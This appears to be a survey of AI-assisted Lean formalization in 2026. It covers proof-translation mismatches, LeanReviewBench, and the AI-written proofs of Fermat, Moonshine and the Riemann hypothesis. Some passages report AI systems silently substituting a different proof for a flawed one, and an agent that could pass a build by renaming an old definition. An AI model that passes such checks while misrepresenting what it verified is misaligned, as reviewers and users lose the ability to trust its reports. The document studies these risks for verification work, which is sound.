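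They also list what others had done by November. Joris Roos formalized an estimate from harmonic analysis, Juan Manfredi formalized one about infinity-harmonic functions, and Alex Kontorovich wrote a direct Lean proof of a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. A volunteer group ran comparator on the released proofs and recorded revisions to the manuscripts. Tejpal Virk's MathVet is an independent review of whether the formal statements match the papers across the whole release, meant to come before ordinary refereeing. Outside checking has advanced one result at a time, and much of it rebuilds or extends OpenAI's arguments rather than just rerunning its files.

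### When the Lean proof is a different proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, ask what a Lean proof shows about the written proof published with it. Suppose someone has correctly translated a theorem into Lean and asks an AI system to translate the written proof as well. The system revises its attempt until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the final attempt proves the theorem, but nothing in this process checks whether it follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

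Their simplest example is the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. The factorization is wrong, because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was sound.

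They then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean files and found similar departures. One is in Lemma 8.6. Write ‖G‖ₘ for the largest size that a function G or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. An operator N takes the derivative of a function in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹ undoes it. The paper and the closest Lean theorem then give, up to constants,

paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄  Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

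The paper's bound is stronger, because it needs control of one derivative fewer. Lean's kernel has not checked it in that form.

It passes a check by hand, though. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂).

1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4).
2. Applying N⁻¹ multiplies that size by at most a constant times 1 + |k|. The paper proves this bound earlier.
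3. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times |k|^m.
4. The result is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−3. About r pairs lie at distance r from the origin, so together they contribute about r × r⁻³ = r⁻², and the sum of these contributions is finite.

With five extra derivatives, the exponent in the last step is −4, and the sum is finite again. F has derivatives of every order, so the Lean proof could take one more derivative.

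The other departure is in the proof that two solutions of the same problem must have the same velocity. The paper bounds a pressure term by one measure of how much the two velocities differ, while the Lean bound also involves the gradient of that difference. The gradient is needed because the paper cites a theorem from the literature about an operator called the Riesz transform, and the Lean proof uses only an easier case of it. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment rather than at almost every moment, as in the paper.

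Neither example exposes an error. Bastounis and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they grant that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, which assumes that its formal statement is the right one. Their examples show that a correct Lean proof does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. In their abstract they go further and warn that the process "may offer no confidence" in the written argument. That is too strong for these two passages, because the Lean proofs keep much of the paper's approach and change how one step is done. The Lean files arguably lend the written proof some support but do not certify it.

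The gap matters to anyone who wants to reuse a lemma. A mathematician who applies the paper's four-derivative bound to a problem where the fifth derivative is not controlled is relying on the paper alone. OpenAI describes its files as formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper. That is accurate if "results" means the main theorem, but if it includes the lemmas, the description overstates what was formalized. Cârstea and Oksanen, who cite Bastounis and colleagues, avoid this problem by stating that their Lean proof is not a line-by-line translation of OpenAI's manuscript and that they set out to verify a statement.

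### Values that Lean supplies when there are none

Lean can also accept a faulty definition without reporting an error. Let n* be the least natural number n for which x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 is always a solution. Let r = 1/(n* + 1) and consider the claim that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. On paper, the claim is about a number that doesn't exist. But Lean's library function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so n* becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the kernel accepts the theorem.

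Bastounis and colleagues use harder versions of this example for an argument about computability. They replace x₁ + x₂ = n with any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Whether the definition makes sense depends on a statement of the form "there is an n such that no choice of the x's solves the equation". This has one more layer of quantifiers than the Π₁ and Σ₁ statements in the section on Lean's checker. A program that could solve the halting problem could settle each n in turn, but it might go on to the next n forever. With nine or more x's, no program can decide all such cases, even one that could solve the halting problem. They conclude that faithful automatic formalization is harder than any computational problem.

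The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion applies to a translator that must decide in every case, without help, whether the author's definition makes sense. No human translator could do that either. A careful one writes "assume that such an n exists" into the formal statement and tells the author. The more practical lesson is to check for default values wherever a definition uses "the least", "the limit" or division, since in Lean 1/0 is 0.

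### Stronger, weaker or different

One of the October manuscripts, HyperbolicObstruction, requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape glued from points, segments and triangles. The Lean statement leaves out "two-dimensional", so it also allows solid pieces. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out the difference and adds that OpenAI acknowledges it in its notes on the scope of the formalization.

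If the paper says that a two-dimensional complex with some property exists, the formal version, which omits the two-dimensional condition, is weaker, because a three-dimensional example would satisfy it. If the paper says that every two-dimensional complex has some property, the formal version is stronger, because it covers more complexes. The title of OpenAI's notes, *A hyperbolic group without a geometric CAT(0) action*, suggests an existence theorem, so the formal version is probably weaker. If so, the kernel has checked that an example exists, and a referee still has to confirm from the written proof that it is two-dimensional.

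The general way to compare a paper's claim with its formal statement is to try to derive each from the other. If the paper's claim follows from the formal statement, the Lean proof covers it. If only the formal statement follows from the paper's claim, the Lean proof covers part of the claim. If neither follows from the other, they are different theorems.

| Change in the formal statement | Effect | Example |
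|---|---|---|
| covers fewer objects | weaker | the Calderón theorem for the ball only |
| assumes more to reach the same bound | weaker | m + 5 derivatives instead of m + 4 |
| omits a property of the thing said to exist | weaker | HyperbolicObstruction, on the likelier reading |
| omits an assumption | stronger | HyperbolicObstruction, on the other reading |
| bounds the same thing by other quantities | may not be comparable | the pressure term in Navier–Stokes |

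The derivations must be short and use little more than the definitions. In logic, any two proved statements imply each other, because "if A then B" is true whenever B is. Bastounis and colleagues imagine a translator who misreads "there are infinitely many odd numbers" as "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Both are theorems, so Lean would accept a proof that they are equivalent, but that proof would not show whether the translation was right.

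A formal statement can look right and cover almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues describe an example from FormalSLT, a Lean project on statistical learning. The theorem is about sums of random steps, like a gambler's gains in a fair game, where the expected gain from each bet is zero given everything known before it. An early version of the formal statement also required each gain to be known before the bet. The expected value of something already known is that thing itself, so every gain had to be zero, and the theorem covered only gamblers who never win or lose anything. The kernel accepted this version as well as the repaired one, which a contributor made by moving one index by one in a change titled "Fix vacuity in empirical-Bernstein CS".

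### How well models and people catch mismatches

Qiu and colleagues built LeanReviewBench to measure whether language models detect such mismatches. They searched the development histories of 18 Lean projects for suspicious changes, recovered the Lean code from before or after each change, and paired it with a claim from a paper or similar source. Of the resulting 197 cases, they count 110 as misaligned. Because they deliberately looked for suspicious changes, that share is not an error rate for Lean projects. They also count a formal statement as misaligned when it is strictly stronger than its source.

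The most common fault, in 48 cases, concerned the conditions under which a theorem applies. Wrong formulas or bounds came next, with 30.

GPT-6.1 Sol did best. The researchers tested each model with a minimal prompt and with a longer one, ReForm, that asks for a structured comparison. The counts below are calculated from their published rates for Sol and exclude the few cases where it gave no usable answer.

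| Prompt | Mismatches missed | Good statements wrongly flagged | Accuracy on all 197 |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimal | 21 of 110 | 12 of 86 | 0.827 |
| ReForm | 8 of 109 | 39 of 85 | 0.746 |

Always answering "misaligned" would score 0.558. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 0.777 with the longer prompt. The other four models scored no higher than 0.650 with either prompt, and the smallest, Gemma 4 E4B, scored below 0.558. Sol with ReForm is the better choice for a first screening despite its lower accuracy, because a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, while a missed mismatch may stay in the library.

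These scores depend on reference labels that a model proposed. GPT-6 Astra judged every case first, and a human annotator decided only the cases where Astra was unsure. Qiu and colleagues call the labels "human-reviewed", which overstates the human role in the cases where Astra was confident. If Astra was confidently wrong, no one was assigned to catch the error, and a model from the same company that made the same mistake would have gained a point for agreeing.

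Sol's reasons were somewhat less reliable than its verdicts. Astra reviewed 101 correct "misaligned" verdicts and found that Sol's reason was consistent with the reference explanation in 92 of them. In one case about a cryptographic protocol, Sol objected to a security definition and explicitly dismissed the algebraic mismatch that was the real problem.

LeanReviewBench has no score for people, but an episode from the spring of 2026 gives some idea of how they would do. Meta announced that AI systems had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations (definitions and theorems). Bastounis and colleagues report that other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users then read the results. According to Meta's paper, the project had formalized 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one of these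 without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry statements the project had proved were already in Mathlib.

Experts found the faults quickly once they looked. People did less well in the histories behind LeanReviewBench, where contributors to serious projects had let in mismatches that someone later had to fix.

Mismatches also distort the tests that developers use to compare AI provers. If a wrong translation makes a problem easier, a model gets credit for a problem it has not solved. Two audits look for such cases in widely used collections. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* covers miniF2F, the benchmark behind one of DeepSeek's false successes. *Ground False* covers another collection and led to a repaired version, ProofNet-Verified.

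### Cutting the reading from 227 items to 14

A theorem in a large project can depend on hundreds of declarations, but many of them are used only in its proof. To understand what `sum_even` means, a reader needs the definition of `IsEven`. The reader can skip the library theorem `Nat.mul_add`, which is used in the proof but doesn't affect the meaning of `sum_even`.

Lean Atlas, by Banri Yanahama and Akiyoshi Sannai, displays a project's declarations as a network, and its component Lean Compass uses this distinction to select the ones a person needs to review. Qiu and colleagues cite the example of a project on Brownian motion, the mathematics of random paths. Its main theorem depends on 227 declarations, of which Lean Compass selects 14 for review.

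LeanReviewBench prepares its cases in a similar way. A program collects every declaration mentioned in the statement. For each one that belongs to the project, it also collects whatever is mentioned in the type and, for a definition, in the content. It repeats this until it finds nothing new, and it never looks inside proofs. In the gambler's case, this reduced a project of 119 files to about ten declarations, including the definition with the faulty index. The median over the benchmark is also ten. Two cases still had more than 4,700 declarations each, too many for any reviewer to read carefully.

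The program lists definitions from Mathlib and other outside libraries by name and type, without expanding them. A reviewer of the example with n* would see that the code takes the least element of a set, but would need to know already that Lean returns 0 for an empty set.

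## Fermat, finite groups and Moonshine: who checks the definitions in a shared library

Anyone who builds on a library relies on whoever checked its definitions. People write, discuss and review Mathlib's definitions. According to de Moura, in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, more than 750 contributors have produced its 2.2 million lines and 270,000 theorems. In the second half of 2026, AI agents wrote Lean developments several times as long as Mathlib. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, warns that such works are too large for any one person to read and check in full. This matters more for some theorems than others, and least for Fermat's Last Theorem.

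### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalize the theorem in Lean since 2024. The project is funded until 2029 and for now assumes several deep results from the 1980s. Anthropic's AI model Claude finished a complete Lean proof between 7 and 17 August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this proof has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and 13 million lines, of which about 2.5 million are generated boilerplate. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) gives the length as about 14 million lines.

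According to Anthropic, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The company describes their guidance as occasional remarks, such as a request to finish Mazur's theorem soon. But the agents built on earlier human work. They followed a published account of Wiles's argument, used Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier project on a special case.

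The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) describes as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent picks a statement and proves it assuming the statements below it, while other agents prove those.

Agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it had argued about a case instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample. If both had missed the mistake, the agents would have wasted time, but the final theorem would have been safe, because nobody can prove a false lemma in a sound theory.

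Prove2Me checks each piece separately, so Anthropic recompiled everything as one Lean project. That build fails if the theorem depends on `sorry` or on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic itself then ran two outside tools, comparator and the independent kernel nanoda, and both accepted the proof. Others can repeat the build, which takes about six hours on a machine with 96 cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard reviewed the proof and agreed that it assumes only the axioms of mathematics.

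### What a reader of Fermat's statement can skip

Guu points out that the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem involves only positive integers, addition, powers and equality. A reader can check it in a minute or two. The numbers have to be positive, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, and n has to exceed 2, because 3² + 4² = 5². The statement uses no division and no "least number such that", so Lean never has to supply a default value for an undefined result.

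The proof also defines modular curves, Galois representations and many other difficult objects, but a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore them. In outline, a counterexample to Fermat would give a certain curve, and that curve would give a modular form of weight 2 and level 2. No such form exists. Write C for "there is a counterexample" and M for "there is such a form". The proof establishes

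C ⇒ M and not M, therefore not C

This is valid whatever M means. If an agent had defined modular forms wrongly but proved both steps anyway, Fermat's Last Theorem would still follow.

The definitions matter again when someone wants to reuse part of the proof. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude for its own assessment. Claude pointed out that the theorems named after Ribet, Mazur and others are restricted versions, and that the project's documentation includes a warning against citing any of them as the general theorem. The files also contain a lot of duplication, with one basic lemma appearing in more than 300 of them. Buzzard concluded from the project that such AI-written proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon". That is plainly true of the final theorem, but anyone building on the intermediate theorems has to read their exact statements.

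### Finite simple groups and the Stacks Project

The start-up Axiom Math has chosen results that people mainly want to build on. In October 2026 it announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom Math's *Notes from the frontier* calls the longest proof in the history of mathematics. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the rotations of a cube, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, the groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The human proof fills around 20,000 journal pages in more than 500 articles, according to the University of Warwick's *Classification of Finite Simple Groups*. Because the proof is so large, *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker, 2026) uses it as a case study of how trust and consensus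 work among mathematicians.

Stating the theorem formally requires defining everything on the list first. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gives a Lean statement without a proof, and explicitly defines most of the sporadic groups by generators and equations. In a 2024 discussion on the Lean community's public chat, preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive, Johan Commelin remarked that this statement covers only the hard half of the classification, namely that every finite simple group is on the list. It leaves out the other half, that every group on the list is simple.

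The missing half would help check the definitions. If someone mistypes an equation and the group labelled "Monster" shrinks to a single element, the real Monster is missing from the list, so the hard half is false and nobody can prove it. But if someone defines one of the families so loosely that it includes every group, the hard half becomes trivially true, and the kernel accepts a proof of it. Trying to prove the missing half would expose this mistake. Once both halves have proofs, the list contains exactly the finite simple groups, although the names of two groups could still be swapped.

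On 4 November Axiom announced a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that the company's agents turned roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. Axiom set up a loose hierarchy and let the agents find their own tasks. At first one of its Lean experts taught them taste, and its chief executive, Carina Hong, believes they later acquired it on their own.

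A library like this has no final theorem that makes its other definitions irrelevant. A geometer may want any of its results, so any of its definitions may appear in a statement that somebody relies on. The book also keeps changing, so a formal version matches the edition its makers worked from and will gradually fall behind. Martineau (2022), in *This Wikipedia of Algebraic Geometry Will Forever Be Incomplete. That’s the Point*, reports that the book passed 7,000 pages early in the pandemic.

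### Four names in the Moonshine theorem

The Monster is the largest sporadic group, and the smallest space on which it acts in a non-trivial way has 196,883 dimensions. The j-invariant is a function from a different field, the study of elliptic curves. With q = e^(2πiτ), it has the series

j(τ) = 1/q + 744 + 196,884q + 21,493,760q² + …

Because 196,884 = 196,883 + 1, mathematicians suspected a connection between j and the Monster, which they called Moonshine. Igor Frenkel, James Lepowsky and Arne Meurman found an object that accounts for it, V♮ ("V natural"). It is a vertex operator algebra, or VOA, an infinite-dimensional space arranged in layers. The dimensions of the layers are the coefficients of j − 744, and the symmetries of V♮ form the Monster. The layer with 196,884 dimensions, known as the Griess algebra, splits into a part with 196,883 dimensions and a line that the Monster leaves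 fixed.

Guu, who works at the University of Alberta, formalized this in three lines, shown here with added comments:

```
theorem moonshineConjecture :
  ∃ e : VOA.Aut Vnat ≃* MonsterGroup,            -- same group
    char Vnat = fun τ => VOA.jInvariant τ - 744  -- same series
```

The symbol `≃*` stands for a one-to-one match between two groups that preserves how their elements combine. So the symmetries of V♮ form the Monster, and the dimensions of V♮ give j − 744, provided the four names have their usual meanings. `Vnat` must be the algebra that Frenkel, Lepowsky and Meurman constructed. `VOA.Aut` must use the standard notion of symmetry, which keeps a special element called the conformal vector fixed. `jInvariant` and `MonsterGroup` must be the usual function and group. The definitions are in two repositories, one on vertex operator algebras and Axiom's on finite simple groups, and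 both are too large to inspect quickly.

Proving the theorem rules out some mistakes in the definitions. If the library divided j by 1,728, as some books do, the last line would be false and could not be proved. Other mistakes would make the theorem easier to prove. If someone had defined `MonsterGroup` as the symmetry group of `Vnat`, the first claim would be true by definition.

A reader who sees only the name `moonshineConjecture` could easily assume that Guu's theorem covers more than it does. The conjecture that John Conway and Simon Norton made, and that Richard Borcherds proved in 1992, is about every element of the Monster. Each element has its own series, and the conjecture identifies all of these series as functions of a special kind. Guu's theorem includes only the series for the element that changes nothing, which is j − 744. Guu states that he formalized one of several versions.

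A later release of the VOA repository covers the other elements, proving that each series satisfies eight conditions that define the special kind of function. An accompanying textbook proves on paper, but not in Lean, that these conditions match the usual definition. The formal statement also asserts only that suitable groups for these functions exist, not that they are the groups Conway and Norton specified.

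A reviewer could check two of the four names, `jInvariant` and `MonsterGroup`, without tracing every definition, much as readers can check square roots and π in Flyspeck. Only one function has j's symmetries, no poles in the upper half-plane, and a series that starts with 1/q + 744. The classification implies that only one simple group has as many elements as the Monster, about 8 × 10^53. Lean proofs that `jInvariant` and `MonsterGroup` have these properties would settle what the two names mean, as long as the properties are stated using definitions the reviewer already accepts. The reviewer would have to read more to check `Vnat` and `VOA.Aut`.

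### Joining two repositories

Axiom had built its repository on newer versions of Lean and Mathlib than the VOA repository used, so the VOA code had to move to compatible versions first. Guu's project then had to connect the two repositories' Lean objects for the Griess algebra, which used different coordinates and different bases.

Any two spaces with 196,884 dimensions match as plain vector spaces, so a match of that kind would have shown nothing. To transfer a fact about the group from one repository to the other, Guu needed a translation between the coordinates and a proof that it preserves the algebra's product and its bilinear form, which serves as a measure of length and angle.

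Lean's kernel checked that this bridge preserves the product and the form. Somebody who understands the mathematics has to judge whether those are the right things to preserve, which depends on what the next user wants to do with the bridge. The finished proof also depends on the project's own copy of the VOA repository, fixed at one version. Guu notes that a kernel check does not determine who will maintain this copy or follow later changes to the original.

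### How a misleading definition spreads

Guu gives the example of a library that defines `IsPrime p` to mean that p is prime and greater than 3. Someone can then correctly prove that every such p leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who assumes that `IsPrime` just means "is prime" will think this holds for all primes, but it fails for 2 and 3.

The same misunderstanding can spread to further results. A second project might use the theorem to prove that p² − 1 is a multiple of 24 for every `IsPrime p`, which is again false for the ordinary primes 2 and 3. A third might state Goldbach's conjecture as the claim that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two `IsPrime` numbers. The smallest such sum is 5 + 5 = 10, so 4 is a counterexample, and the kernel would accept a "disproof" of Goldbach's conjecture. A definition that is too narrow makes claims about all primes weaker,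 but makes claims that suitable primes exist stronger.

If someone announced a disproof of Goldbach's conjecture, someone else would soon look up the definition. The weakened theorems are more dangerous, because they are true and look ordinary. People then keep building on definitions and theorems whose meaning nobody has checked, which Guu calls semantic debt.

### Why a successful rebuild is not enough

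Projects that depend on a library have to adapt when it changes. By Claude's count, moving the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of those needed individual repair. A clean rebuild and another run of comparator are enough to verify Fermat's theorem itself after the move, since the few symbols in its statement are easy to check again.

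Lean can rebuild a library without errors even when the meaning of `IsPrime` has changed. Suppose version 1 has the ordinary definition and version 2 adds the condition p > 3. Every theorem that starts with "for every prime p" is still true, since it now covers fewer numbers, and its proof may well compile unchanged, but the theorem no longer applies to 2 and 3.

If someone instead corrects a narrow definition in the library, the theorem about remainders stops compiling. An agent repairing the build can add "p > 3" to the statement, so that readers see the condition. It can also bring back the old definition under a new name, which Lean accepts too, but which leaves readers as misinformed as before.

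A project can avoid the upgrade by staying on the old version, as Guu's frozen copy does. It then misses any corrections in the new one, and catching up gets harder as the versions diverge. Staying on an old version of Lean itself can likewise mean keeping a kernel with known soundness bugs.

Guu concludes that the maintainer, not the prover, is now the bottleneck. Each repository will need a group of experts who review changes, explain what they mean for users, and take responsibility for the versions they support. He argues that later users cannot easily repeat this work, so even when maintainers have done it, it "can only be trusted".

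Maintainers can turn part of their judgment into tests that anyone can run. If the library includes a theorem that every whole number above 1 has an `IsPrime` factor, changing the definition to require p > 3 will break the build, because 2 will no longer have such a factor. Later users can rerun the test on every new version with almost no effort. But an expert still has to choose tests that distinguish the right definition from wrong ones, and few people know enough to do that for vertex operator algebras.

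### Mathlib, Palomar and signed assertions

Mathlib is the most careful example of shared review. People review each contribution, and they prefer a general theorem, proved once, to many special cases. Contributors must disclose their use of language models and understand everything AI wrote for them. According to Claude's assessment, the Fermat proof would be kept out because it has no comments, its results are too specialized, and more than 900 of its files exceed the library's length limit. Mathlib already had over 2,600 open contributions in mid-2026. Reviewers could skip the proofs in the Stacks formalization, but checking the definitions and statements of a 7,654-page book would still take a lot of work.

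The case for sharing that work is strong. De Moura told the Simons Foundation that mathematicians value Lean because it lets them work with people they have never met. One person sets out the architecture of a project, and others fill in the gaps. As Guu describes it, Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* envisions formal mathematics that people can explore, learn from and build on. Guu shares the ambition but thinks reliable reuse has to come first. That is compatible with de Moura's account, since the person who sets out the architecture also has to get the definitions right. Wide use also tests a definition, because each new project is another chance to find that an expected theorem fails.

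Several newer collections reduce reviewers' work in different ways. Lean FRO reports that Kim Morrison has launched Palomar, a registry of Lean-verified mathematics. A registry can help people find existing proofs, but a listing is evidence that the definitions are right only if somebody has reviewed them. Lean Pool, an archive of independent projects, automatically rejects `sorry` and extra axioms, then has a language model review each project's fit and significance. Tau Ceti is a single library that AI systems build from roadmaps audited by people. Its human maintainers also write the review rules, but only AI systems review the code. This saves the most labour, but the best model tested on LeanReviewBench still missed some mismatches.

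Dale Miller, a computer scientist at the French institute Inria, has proposed with Farah Al Wardani and Kaustuv Chaudhuri that people exchange formal assertions directly. Someone who has checked a theorem publishes a signed record of it, together with the definitions and lemmas it depends on. Others who trust the signer can then use the theorem without rechecking its proof, even in a different proof assistant. Each record's address is computed from its content, so a changed definition gets a new address and the old signature no longer covers it.

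Miller and his colleagues designed this for assertions that a proof checks, but reviewers could sign judgments about meaning too. An expert might certify that one exact version of `MonsterGroup` is the Monster, and the certificate would be valid for every project that uses that version. Projects could then share Guu's maintainers more easily. However, even a harmless edit would change the fingerprint, so reviewers would have to sign again or someone would have to prove that the old and new definitions agree. Users would have to decide whose signature to accept, and few people know both Lean and vertex operator algebras well enough to give one.

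## The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website, along with about 17 million lines of Lean he had produced with Claude. The code proves the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, so a reader doesn't have to trust any definition that Alpöge or Claude wrote.

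### One line of Mathlib

The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For a complex number s with real part greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ⋯

The series has no finite sum for most other values of s. But only one function agrees with the series wherever the real part of s is above 1 and is differentiable at every complex number except 1. Mathematicians call this function ζ. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

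Mathlib states this as follows, with line breaks and comments added:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                            -- the variable
    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)            -- first condition
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))   -- second condition
    (_ : s ≠ 1),                       -- third condition
    s.re = 1 / 2                       -- conclusion
```

- `Prop` means that `RiemannHypothesis` is a proposition. The definition gives the claim a name without asserting it.
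- `∀ (s : ℂ)` means "for every complex number s". Each bracket that starts with an underscore is a condition on s. The underscore takes the place of a name, because nothing later refers to the condition.
- `riemannZeta s = 0` means that s is a zero.
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` means that no natural number n gives s = −2(n + 1). Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so this excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. If they started at 1, the zero at −2 would not be excluded and the statement would be false.
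- `s ≠ 1` excludes the one point where ζ has no value. Lean needs a value there anyway, and Mathlib's happens to be about −0.98. Since that isn't zero, the condition changes nothing, but it saves the reader from having to look this up.
- `s.re = 1 / 2` means that the real part of s is one half. Lean reads 1/2 as 0.5 here because `s.re` is a real number. Between natural numbers, Lean's division rounds down and 1/2 is 0.

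The remaining name to check is `riemannZeta`. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they built the theory behind it. Mathlib contains proofs that `riemannZeta` equals the series when the real part of s is above 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only ζ has both properties, so a reader can rely on these two theorems and skip the definition. Loeffler and Stoll also used the theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which implies that infinitely many primes end in 7. This was a good test of their definitions, completed well before anyone offered a proof of the hypothesis.

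The hypothesis also has an equivalent form without complex numbers, which Jeffrey Lagarias found in 2002. Write σ(n) for the sum of the divisors of n, and H for 1 + 1/2 + ⋯ + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when every n ≥ 1 satisfies

σ(n) ≤ H + e^H log H

For n = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. A program can test any given n, so this is a Π₁ statement, and a Lean proof of it is reliable as long as Lean's theory is consistent.

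### What Alpöge released

The archive contains 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). It is about seven times the size of Mathlib, and only one file has comments. In the note, Alpöge says the work began on 6 October and the breakthrough came on 15 November. He wrote that he had chosen the direction and that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

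Alpöge also wrote that a version in ordinary prose had come to more than 250,000 pages, and many news reports gave this as the reason there was no paper. On 23 November he apologized and said he had been joking, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Estimates based on the figure therefore have no basis, including one in the Chinese press that a shortened version of the code would fill fewer than 1,300 pages.

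The code proves five theorems. One is Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, and others extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, which are series like ζ with a repeating pattern of coefficients. The simplest is

1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + ⋯

At s = 1 this is the series for π/4 that the Flyspeck team used to test its definition of π. The generalized Riemann hypothesis for these functions is that all their zeros with real part between 0 and 1 have real part 1/2.

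### The checks of 20 and 21 November

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human project on Fermat's Last Theorem, posted four questions to ask about any Lean code from an AI system: whether the Lean version of the theorem means the same as the original, whether all the files compile, whether they really prove that version, and whether the proof takes advantage of a kernel bug (summarized in Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies that the proof passes all four checks. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement on 21 November.

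Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. One of them, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, published his logs as he went. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled on the day of the release. He used Lean 4.33.1, which includes the August repairs.

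To confirm that the code proves the right theorem, volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Checks with Comparator and a second tool both showed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Sutherland compared his 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official ones and found them identical byte for byte, which rules out a hidden change to a definition in the library. The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

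Lean's official kernel and several others accepted the exported proof. Nanoda took just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Lean4Lean stopped at its default step limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Con-leche was the fastest, taking 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. An older version had returned no verdict because it did not support one kind of type in the proof.

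Con-leche and its relative con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, the kind of guarantee Mario Carneiro had been working towards with Lean4Lean. The guarantee assumes set theory, so it helps only people who accept set theory, as most mathematicians do. Users also have to trust the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Joachim Breitner wrote con-leche after the summer's soundness bugs, as he recounts in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). He adds that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

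Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks from Alpöge's archive, separately from the joint statement. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all the files compiled, that Lean's kernel accepted every one on a second pass, and that nanoda checked 1,484,729 declarations without error. He also searched the source for hidden assumptions and explained why each of the five formal statements means what it should.

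Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a Claude model helped both to write the proof and to run the checks on it. This would be a serious weakness if theirs were the only checks, but both men published enough for others to repeat the work, and dozens of people compiled the code themselves. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can download the exported proof and run con-leche on it in minutes.

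The joint statement covers only the classical hypothesis, although much of the press coverage treated everything in Alpöge's note as equally certain.

| Claim | Status at the beginning of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | certified in the joint statement |
| generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions | passed Sutherland's and Rubinstein's checks, but not part of the joint statement |
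| extended hypothesis, for the zeta functions of number fields | Alpöge expects the method to prove it |

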